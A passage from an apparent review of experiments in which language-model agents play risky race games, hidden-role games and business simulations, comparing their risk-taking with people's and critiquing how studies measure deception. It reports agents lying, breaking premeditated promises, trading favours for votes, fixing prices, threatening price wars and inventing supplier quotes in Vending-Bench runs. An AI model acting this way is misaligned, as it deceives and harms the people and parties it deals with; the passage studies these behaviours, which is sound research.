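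In another check, the researchers presented the same game through eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories produced different play from an abstract version of the game when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Swapping the letters should not affect a player who understands the game. But the model had failed the comprehension test for this version, with only 12.5 percent of state updates correct, so the researchers treat the result as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt and not as evidence about strategy.

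The researchers ran the audit on only one small, older model, not on the Claude, GPT and Gemini models whose play they later compared with people's. Those models may well follow the race far better, but nobody has checked.

### How often agents played Unsafe

Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent, closest to GPT-5.4-nano.

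Averages like these don't show how the models responded to risk. The table gives rates for five of the models over whole races, and people's rates from the second round on.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
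| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

The two small GPT models hardly reacted to risk, while the Gemini models played Unsafe less often as it rose. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. It played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high, so none of its races had an Unsafe rate close to its 33 percent average.

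That pattern would suit two copies playing for a high joint score. Over nine rounds, two companies that always play Safe get 59 points each. Two that always play Unsafe can expect 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. Always playing Safe becomes better for the pair once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent. Claude Opus 5 may be choosing based on these payoffs, or it may simply accept a 10 percent risk and avoid a 90 percent one. Races against a scripted rival that always plays Safe would help distinguish these explanations, because playing Unsafe once would then score far more than never playing it, even at high risk.

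As a theoretical benchmark, the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. It played Unsafe 99 percent of the time at low risk, 98 percent at medium risk and 2 percent at high risk. None of the five models in the table shows such a drop between medium and high risk. The models need not match the benchmark, because the simulation describes which strategies spread over many generations, not what an agent should do in one race against its own copy.

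The researchers also trained a statistical program to predict each player's next choice from five facts: both players' last moves, the gap between the players in the race, the level of risk and the round number. The opponent's last move carried the most weight in the predictions for people (48 percent of the total) and for Claude Sonnet 5 (51 percent). For GPT-5-nano, the gap carried the most weight, at 44 percent, but that figure means little because the program's predictions for that model were no better than guessing when both kinds of choice counted equally. The predictions for people were only slightly better.

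Both copies of Claude Opus 5 were reacting to the same level of risk, so each copy's last move predicted the other's next move without influencing it. The large weight on the opponent's last move, 43 percent, is therefore misleading.

### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles with equally likely outcomes, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to either 2 or 70. The choice measured how much risk they accepted when real money was at stake. Pairs then raced under the rules above, with the 100-point prize worth £2. After each round, both players saw the moves, points, steps and accumulated risk.

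The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People played Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. The correlation between accepting risk in the gambles and playing Unsafe was also practically zero (−0.015 across 341 participants).

Unsafe play was somewhat more common at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that condition after seeing the first results. Its participants also came from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in the 10 percent group and 24 of the 105 in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and gamble choice, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

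The state of the race did predict Unsafe play. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 percent when the player had last played Safe and the gap was average. This was the most consistent result, although it shrank and narrowly missed significance in the registered analysis, which let the general level of Unsafe play differ between pairs. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to play Unsafe from the start.

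The effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is weaker. If both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and only when the analysis included the player's first move of the race. But among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play it again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not preregister this analysis and describe it as exploratory. It tentatively suggests that people take risks to catch up, but a new experiment would have to confirm this.

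### A risk persona is not a risk preference

The researchers who tested language models also used the six gambles as a scale for personas. They wrote six descriptions of a company executive, from very cautious (level 1) to very bold (level 6), and tried all six on seven models, not including the two Gemini Flash-Lite models. The table shows how much Unsafe play rose from the lowest level to the highest.

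| Model | Rise in Unsafe play, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

These are among the largest effects in any experiment of this kind. Raising the real maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent had changed how often GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe by only 1 percentage point. A description of its executive moved it from almost never playing Unsafe to almost always doing so, even though the description changed no payoff. For Gemini 3 Flash the two effects were closer, at 46 points for the real risk and 63 for the persona.

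Among people, average Unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent, from the most cautious gamblers to the boldest. The experiments on people and models measured different things, so they don't show that risk preference matters more to models. The participants revealed their attitude to risk by choosing a gamble, and then played the race. At every move, the agents read a description of how their executive felt about risk, which hinted at what to do. A fair comparison would give an agent the gambles first, without a persona, and test whether its choice predicted its play in the race.

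An auction experiment in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) suggests that models treat such descriptions as instructions, even when they have no bearing on the best move. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth is then the best plan for cautious and bold bidders alike, so a persona about risk gives no reason to bid differently. Models underbid by 2.67 on average without a persona and by 4.71 when told they were risk-averse. A risk-seeking persona made Claude overbid by 8.40.

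### Leaders, trailers and reverse causation

If people take risks to catch up, agents might do the same. In races with more than two companies, the researchers compared leaders, trailers and companies in between. A leader had the most steps before the round or was tied for the most, and a trailer was alone in last place. The table shows how often each group played Unsafe, with the six personas grouped into three pairs.

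| Model and persona | Leaders | Middle | Trailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious (levels 1–2) | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate (levels 3–4) | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, bold (levels 5–6) | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, cautious (levels 1–2) | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
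| GPT-5.4-nano, moderate (levels 3–4) | 95.7% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, bold (levels 5–6) | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended almost entirely on its persona, and rank had little effect. Some of its cells also contain very few decisions. The zero for cautious agents that were behind, for example, is based on only nine, because agents that all play Safe stay level.

With no persona or a cautious one, trailing GPT-5-nano agents took more risks than leaders, as the falling-behind account predicts, but with moderate and bold personas, leaders took more. A bold agent may become bolder when it is winning, though this pattern alone does not establish that.

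The rules of the race may offer a simpler explanation. Every company moves at least one step each round and can gain an extra half step only by playing Unsafe. A company's rank therefore depends only on how many Unsafe moves it has made compared with the others. Comparing leaders with trailers means comparing agents that have taken more risks with agents that have taken fewer.

Suppose one agent plays Unsafe in 80 percent of rounds and another in 20 percent, and both ignore rank. After eight rounds, the first has moved 11.2 steps on average and the second 8.8. The first agent will usually lead because it takes more risks. The researchers think this effect of risk-taking on rank probably explains the pattern under the moderate and bold personas.

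The opposite pattern may be an artefact too. All companies are tied in round one, so all count as leaders, and they remain leaders for as long as everyone plays Safe. Races where everyone plays Safe to the end therefore add many Safe choices to the leaders' total and none to the trailers'. Trailers exist only in races where some company has already played Unsafe, and the agents in those races may have been more inclined to take risks anyway. GPT-5-nano's trailers could therefore play Unsafe at a higher rate than its leaders even if being behind had no effect on their choices.

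In a two-player race, the winner is always the player with more Unsafe rounds, so winners must play Unsafe more often than losers. The difference was 16 percentage points for human players and about 20 for the models. The researchers report this as a limited similarity between people and models, but that interpretation also needs care.

The analysis of how humans respond to falling behind handles the problem somewhat better, because it accounts for both players' last moves and the player's first move. Habit would also tend to hide the effect of falling behind, since habitual risk-takers end up ahead. But a player is behind because the rival has played Unsafe more often, so an Unsafe move from behind may be a response to the rival's whole record rather than an attempt to catch up.

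### Three, four and five companies

Theory predicts more Unsafe play in larger races. *To regulate or not* considers a race with a prize far larger than the round earnings, in which players tend to copy successful strategies. If Unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, the group does better when everyone plays Safe once the risk of always playing Unsafe exceeds 33 percent, however many companies there are. But Safe play spreads only above a much higher threshold,

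1 − 1 / (1.5 × *N* × *H*),

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*. The threshold is 78 percent for two companies, 88 percent for three, 92 percent for four and 94 percent for five. As the group grows, it becomes more likely that at least one company plays Unsafe and takes the prize from the rest.

The language models' results were less regular. Two models each played against copies of themselves in races of three, four and five players, with ten races for each combination of model, race size and risk.

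| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |

Unsafe play peaked at four companies for both models, then fell at five. For GPT-5.4-nano the differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5-nano's rise from three companies to four is larger, but each figure in the table comes from only 30 races. The researchers also calculated their uncertainty ranges as if each decision were independent. Decisions in the same race affect one another, so the true ranges are wider.

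The biggest change may come when a race goes from two companies to three. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe in 50 to 58 percent of decisions in two-company races, depending on the risk, and in more than 80 percent in races with three or more companies. This is also the least reliable comparison, because the two-company races came from a separate set of runs not matched to the larger races.

Adding companies also changes the payoffs. The next table assumes that the market stays at 4 points a round and the prize at 100. The last two columns are for a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, in which all the other companies play Safe.

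| Companies | Points per round if all play Safe | Total from always playing Safe | Expected total from one Unsafe round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 59 | 103 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 36 | 97 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 95 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 18 | 93 |

In a five-company race, companies that all play Safe lose points every round, and deviating once multiplies the expected total by about five, compared with less than double in a two-player race. An agent that cared only about points would therefore have more reason to take a risk in the larger race, even if it ignored the number of rivals itself. The prompt is also longer, and the agent has to track more companies' progress, which the audited model did badly. For these reasons, the researchers don't interpret their results as an effect of group size.

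### An experiment that would separate the three

To measure the effect of rank, experimenters have to assign it. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, found a natural version of this assignment in professional football. When two teams play each other twice, chance decides which one plays at home first. That team is more likely to lead after the first match because of home advantage, which is unrelated to its ability or willingness to take risks.

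With agents, giving one randomly chosen company a head start of half a step would be enough to separate the effect of rank from that of habit, because leaders and trailers would then have the same habits on average. Experimenters could also use a method from the race study, which saved positions from earlier races and asked a model for a single new move. They would change only the steps in the saved record, leave the past moves alone, and tell the model that the difference comes from a head start. Because the model's answer doesn't affect any later round, its habits can't change its rank.

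A head start changes a company's best move as well as its standing. Against Safe rivals, a company half a step ahead will win without taking any risk, while one half a step behind needs an Unsafe round to draw level. If leading and trailing companies play differently, that could therefore be good strategy. An experiment to test whether agents also dislike being behind for its own sake should replace the prize in half of the races with the same fixed payment to every company. The setback would have to threaten every company in both versions. Otherwise, without the prize, first place would bring only a disadvantage, and agents would have a reason to hang back.

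An experiment could vary persona independently of position. One agent would receive no persona, a cautious description, a bold one, or a neutral sentence of the same length. The race study already included a neutral description of this kind. Scripted rivals would fill the other seats, so a bold persona couldn't change the agent's play indirectly by provoking them.

The effect of group size is harder to isolate. If the market is worth 2 points per company, each company earns 1 point a round when all play Safe and 2 when all play Unsafe, however many are in the race. The prize can't stay constant in every respect as companies are added. A fixed prize of 100 points gives each company a smaller share in a tie, while a prize of 50 points per company keeps that share the same but makes outright victory worth more. Running both versions would show whether the result depends on how the prize is set.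 To control for prompt length, some two-player races could include reports on three other companies that compete in a separate market and don't affect the outcome.

Four group sizes, three ranks (ahead, level and behind) and four persona conditions make 48 combinations. Testing a hundred saved game positions for each would take 4,800 calls to a model under one prize rule, fewer than the 6,120 decisions in the races of three to five companies. Experimenters could also use these positions to check whether models calculate correctly. In separate calls, each model would update the steps and risk after a given move and work out the value of one more Unsafe round. Experimenters could then compare how the models that calculated correctly played with how the others did.

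## Lying, bluffing and broken agreements

In most of the games described so far, agents could influence one another only through their moves. Agents that can also talk can make deals and mislead each other. Studies differ on how often agents lie, from nearly every round to hardly ever, partly because researchers count different things as lies.

### What counts as deception

Suppose three sellers buy drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and one of them tells the other two that it pays $2. This is a lie if the seller knows the real price, but only a mistake if it has lost track of its costs.

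A seller makes a misleading omission if it recommends a supplier for quick delivery but leaves out that the supplier charges double. Every word may be true, but the other players reach the wrong conclusion.

If a seller agrees to charge at least $2.15 and later charges $2.14, it breaks a promise. The promise was deceptive only if the seller already meant to break it when it agreed. A seller that cuts its price because a rival did so first has broken an agreement without lying.

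A bluff is a misleading move that the rules allow and the other players expect, such as a large poker bet with weak cards. It is deception because the player is trying to create a false belief, but nobody who knows the rules relies on bets being honest.

Games also differ in how strongly they encourage deception. Some hidden roles require it. In the party game Mafia, for example, the other players will soon vote out anyone who admits to being a killer. Such a role changes the payoffs, unlike a persona. Other games only permit deception, because announcements aren't binding or the prompt says that players may lie. Sometimes an agent deceives even though nobody suggested it. Unprompted deception is the best evidence of an agent's own tendencies, because an agent whose role requires lying is only following instructions when it lies.

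### How researchers detect it

The most direct way to check for lies is to compare what an agent says with the game's log. If the log places an agent in one room and the agent claims to have been in another, the claim is false. But the log can't show whether the agent lied or made a mistake, and this method misses omissions.

Researchers can check for lying by comparing an agent's public statements with its private notes. If an agent writes privately that it will betray a partner and then publicly promises loyalty, the false promise is unlikely to be a mistake. However, the model generates the notes too, and they may not reflect how it chose its move. This method also cannot detect lies by agents that write no notes.

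Another option is to test whether other players, or a separate model reading the transcript, can identify the deceiver. The result also depends on how good the detector is, so a clumsy liar can do well among inattentive players.

People can read the agents' messages and label the deceptive ones, but they often disagree about vague statements. Labelling thousands of messages by hand also takes too long, so researchers usually have a language model do most of the labelling and check a small sample of its labels against human judgement.

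### More listeners and more partners

A lie is harder to maintain in front of more people. If each listener independently has a 10 percent chance of seeing through it, the chance that nobody does is 81 percent with two listeners and 53 percent with six.

If the listeners are copies of one model, though, they are likely to notice and miss the same things, so a lie that fools one may fool all six. A listener that sees through the lie must also convince the others.

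More players can also help a liar. An agent that has cheated one partner can turn to another, who may not know about it. There are also more players to suspect. In a four-player game with one hidden killer, an innocent player who accuses another player at random picks the killer one time in three, compared with one time in seven in an eight-player game.

### Roles that require lying

In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest are bystanders. During the day, everyone talks and then votes to eliminate one player. At night, the mafia kill a bystander. The bystanders win if they eliminate all the mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players.

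In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 ten-player games with two mafia members each. They removed the eliminated players' roles from the daytime transcripts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the two mafia members. They did the same with 28 games between people, and treated a lower success rate as a sign of better deception. The table shows the success rates, with the number of games in brackets.

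| Transcript up to | At least one found, model games | At least one found, human games | Both found, model games | Both found, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) | 0% | 11% |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) | 9% | 11% |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) | 13% | 17% |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) | 22% | 13% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% | 8% | 13% |

Random guessing would find at least one mafia member in about 38 percent of the model games and 40 percent of the human ones.

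Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. On the first day, GPT-4 Turbo found a mafia member in 11 of 35 model games and 13 of 28 human games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the fourth day it did better on the model games, though few games lasted that long. The overall figures also count each game up to four times, once for each day.

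The model and human transcripts differ in ways unrelated to deception. A model game contained about 269 messages averaging 110 words, and a human game about 73 messages averaging 6 words. GPT-4 Turbo therefore had to find the mafia in roughly 30,000 words per model game, compared with about 430 per human game. All ten players in a model game were copies of GPT-4o, so the mafia may also have been hard to spot because everyone wrote alike.

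In the video game Among Us, impostors try to kill the crewmates, who win by completing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2. When a player reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors exchanged three rounds of messages and then voted.

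Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini to sort deceptive messages into three types. Falsification means stating something false, such as an invented alibi, and concealment means leaving out a relevant fact. Equivocation means misleading others by being vague, such as by saying one was near a room but didn't really see what happened. Equivocation made up 91.2 percent of the deceptive messages, falsification 2.2 percent and concealment 0.7 percent. The rest were missing or unclear. They suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but does little to prevent vagueness.

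The labels may exaggerate the amount of deliberate evasion. Gemini also labelled crewmates' messages, and equivocation was the most common type for them too. Crewmates have no secret to protect, so some of this equivocation was probably vague talk. In a check on 50 messages, Gemini agreed with human labels 86 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. But when one label is this common, a labeller can reach high agreement by using it almost every time, so the check is weak evidence of how accurately Gemini labelled falsification and concealment.

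None of the three types predicted which side won. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But these games also have more meetings, and therefore more messages of every kind.

This is one of the few studies of deception that varied the number of players. Larger crews took longer to hold their first meeting and eject their first player, and they won slightly more often. The extra wins may not reflect better lie detection, because impostors have to kill more crewmates to beat a larger crew.

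### Choosing a dishonest role

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets agents decide whether to take a deceptive role. Five players go through three missions, and before each one, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators earn points by playing cards that help the mission and by correctly accusing a defector. Defectors earn points by playing harmful cards, plus a bonus if they sabotage the mission and escape accusation.

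The game keeps the same rules across ten different stories. In a hospital, for example, defectors secretly give some patients priority, and in a fantasy adventure they sabotage a quest. Olson and colleagues used these stories to try to get around what game designers call the magic circle, where players suspend ordinary morals because they know they are playing a game. The table shows how often five of the twelve models chose to cooperate.

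| Model | All ten stories | Fantasy | Hospital | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 76% | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 71% | 97% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 12% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 85% | 36% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 13% | 29% | 16% |

Models behaved very differently under the same incentives, and the story also affected most of them. Claude and GPT-4o defected mainly in the fantasy and criminal stories. The fantasy result fits the idea of the magic circle, in which ordinary moral rules are relaxed during play. In the criminal story, the cooperators are carrying out a crime and the defectors are helping undercover police, so defecting may be the more ethical choice. An average over all ten stories therefore mixes two different reasons for defecting.

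Defecting was also a reasonable way to seek points. To compensate for the risk of accusation, Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that a lone defector would, by their estimate, earn more on average than a cooperator. Gemini defected most often but ranked eleventh of the twelve models in overall skill. Claude ranked first and, though it rarely defected, was also the most successful defector.

Olson and colleagues write that all the models were willing to lie outright, but their own labels don't show this. They had GPT-4o classify the deceptive messages that worked, and for ten of the twelve models it labelled none as false statements. The highest rate was 9 percent, for a DeepSeek model. Most messages steered the discussion or shifted blame. As in Among Us, outright falsehoods were rare, at least according to a language model's labels.

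### Saying one thing and doing another

In games without hidden roles, researchers can compare what agents announce with what they do next. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also asked each agent for a private plan, to separate lies from changes of mind. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote down their plans, took turns announcing an action, saw all the announcements and then acted. An announcement counted as broken if the agent did something else, and the break counted as premeditated if the agent's plan already differed from its announcement.

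No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the six games. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97 percent of the time in one game and 15 percent in another. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 62 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10 to 99 percent. Where broken announcements were most common, more than 90 percent of them were premeditated. But in a game where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated.

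The prompt for the private plan asked agents what they planned to do and, separately, what they would say, but it didn't mention lying. After each round, agents also rated one another on a trust scale, where the lowest score meant a player would "definitely defect/lie". Both prompts may have suggested to agents that announcements and actions could differ.

The diner's dilemma shows why a high rate of broken announcements need not mean harmful deception. In this game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. With Shi and colleagues' payoffs, everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 points, and each of the others loses 1.2.

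GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap orders, placed expensive ones and earned 2 points each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive orders and placed cheap ones. The cheap orders helped the group, and the Llama agents earned 2.99 points each.

Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. When GPT-5.2 and Claude agents played at the same table, about nine in ten announced a cheap order in the first round and then placed an expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced their expensive orders truthfully. Their ratings of trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2 points.

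Llama did badly when it played with other models. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 points a round with four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with self-play, where Llama agents ignored their own announcements. A habit of ordering the cheap dish would also leave Llama open to exploitation, but habit can't be the whole explanation either. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in nearly every round of self-play, but in only about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude, so it did respond to the other players. It also earned less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which fits the idea that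 it trusted what they said.

### Promises, managers and votes

In *When Agents Lie*, agents can punish a broken promise only through their later moves. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to a public goods game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round, and the program multiplies their contributions by 1.6 and shares the total equally. The manager sees what each agent contributed and can reward or punish the others. In most versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds.

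Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken when an agent's contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25 percent. Across all experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3 percent of its promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok 3 also cooperated poorly, usually contributing nothing when it had no manager, but it was not misleading because it rarely promised to contribute anything.

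The next table shows how often agents' contributions contradicted their messages. Everyone saw public punishments and the manager's reasons for them, but the target of an anonymous punishment saw only that it had lost tokens.

| Model | Public punishment | Anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% |
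| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest, but the increases are small and each condition had at most five games. Five agents in five games of 20 rounds can send at most 500 public messages, so GPT-4o's 2.4 percent is at most 12 messages. The classifier also turned vague language into numbers, so it could treat a general statement in favour of cooperation as a promise of about 17.5 tokens and count an agent that then gave 10 as a liar.

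Paying the manager had a clearer effect. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen privately offered favours for votes. When the job paid 5 extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did so too, but GPT-4o never did. Agents kept 18 percent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish. Voters broke 39 percent and managers 33 percent. Both sides had reason to cheat. A voter had nothing to lose by taking the favour and voting for someone else, and a manager no longer needed the vote once elected.

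### Permission to lie

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compared deception that a prompt permits with deception that nobody suggested. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents managed industry, armies and a shared natural environment for up to 40 turns. Each had about five neighbours and could attack one of them per turn. Before each turn, agents declared which neighbour, if any, they would attack. In some games, the prompt included permission to lie.

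Bhandary and colleagues counted a declaration as a lie if the agent's next move didn't match it. They classed lies as bluffs (the agent declared an attack but didn't make it), diversions (it attacked a different neighbour) and backstabs (it attacked after promising peace). The lie rate was 44 percent when the prompt didn't mention lying and 65 percent when it allowed lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17 to 34 percent of declarations. Backstabs made up no more than about 2 percent.

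The 44 percent probably includes many changes of plan. Between the declaration and the attack, the intended target may have built up its army or lost everything to someone else. Without private plans like those in *When Agents Lie*, there is no way to tell how many of these agents meant what they said. The 21-percentage-point increase is better evidence of deliberate deception, because agents had reasons to change their plans in both conditions.

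The low rate of backstabbing is also hard to interpret, because Bhandary and colleagues give it as a share of all declarations. If agents rarely promised peace, the rate would be low even if they broke most of those promises.

More agents survived when lying was allowed (40 percent, compared with 26 percent when it wasn't), although they attacked somewhat more often. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, survival rose from 32 to 47 percent. This information hardly changed how often agents lied, but it may have helped them decide whom to believe.

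### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players capture chips and eliminate one another until only one is left. Players can make any deals, but none are binding, and a player eventually has to betray an ally to win.

In January 2026, the developer of an online version tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B in 162 games. With three chips per player, games lasted about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67 percent of them and Gemini 9 percent. With seven chips, games lasted about 54 turns, and Gemini won 90 percent and GPT-OSS 10 percent. The developer concluded that short tests underestimate how well a capable model can deceive.

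Gemini deceived other players in mixed games. It offered to hold their chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then kept them. In 16 games against copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank. The copies agreed to take turns and mentioned this arrangement 377 times. This may be because Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with strong ones, as the developer argues, or because the scheme had little chance of working against players that would think of it themselves.

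Readers doubted that the reversal showed much about deception. One noted that Gemini faced little competition, since its three opponents were smaller open models and two of them won none of the long games. The same reader played against Kimi, which kept making mistakes about who held which chips and claimed that players were out when everyone was still in the game. A model that can keep track of the board has a growing advantage as games get longer, whether or not it lies. The reader suggested a tournament with many more models, but noted that results would still depend on how many skilled players were in each game.

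The developer also found 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. GPT-OSS wrote no private notes in 146 games, so this method could not have caught it lying. The developer described its talk as "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth, but the lack of notes doesn't show that the model had no such regard.

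### Price agreements between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, several agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. They can email one another, trade and send money. Each agent's score is its final bank balance. Agents often agree on prices, which is collusion and is separate from making false claims or breaking agreements. Price agreements aren't necessarily deceptive, since sellers that keep to them don't mislead each other.

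Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in an Arena run in February 2026 and directed competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and showed none of the earlier models' deceptive behaviour. In one run, it considered whether an agreement might count as collusion, concluded that the simulation didn't forbid it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened price wars against sellers that undercut the agreed price.

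Opus 4.8 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but this doesn't show that collusion is unprofitable, because Opus 4.8 made other costly mistakes. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty.

In June, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five runs. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 refused them all, but Fable 5 still came last.

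Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest drinks, so when two sellers agree on a high price, a third can profit by refusing to join and undercutting them both. GPT-5.5's success therefore doesn't show whether it refused on principle or to make more money.

Five runs is a small sample, and Andon Labs also ran other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

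In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed, knowing that their rivals were AI systems but not which models. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

The cut cost Sol one cent per bottle. If every customer buys the cheapest drink, three sellers at $2.15 each earn about 22 cents per customer on average, while a lone seller at $2.14 earns 64 cents. The same temptation makes large cartels hard to sustain. Sol broke the agreement so quickly that it probably never meant to keep it, but only its private reasoning from before the proposal could confirm that.

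| Model | Approximate final balance, July round | Agreements broken, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | 1 |

The balances come from the Japanese news site TechFeed, which gives the same counts of broken agreements as other reports. Opus 5 broke by far the most, but the reports don't say how many agreements each model made, so its rate may not be the highest. It also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. Nothing in the game's rules required the false quotes.

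Several press reports got Opus 5's result wrong. Vending Times (2026), for example, wrote that it finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure is its average over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, in which a single agent runs a business (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Opus 5 came second in the July competition. The error makes it look as if Opus 5 earned the most by breaking agreements, but it had no rivals to deceive in the runs that produced the $11,182 average.

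### Good play or a disposition?

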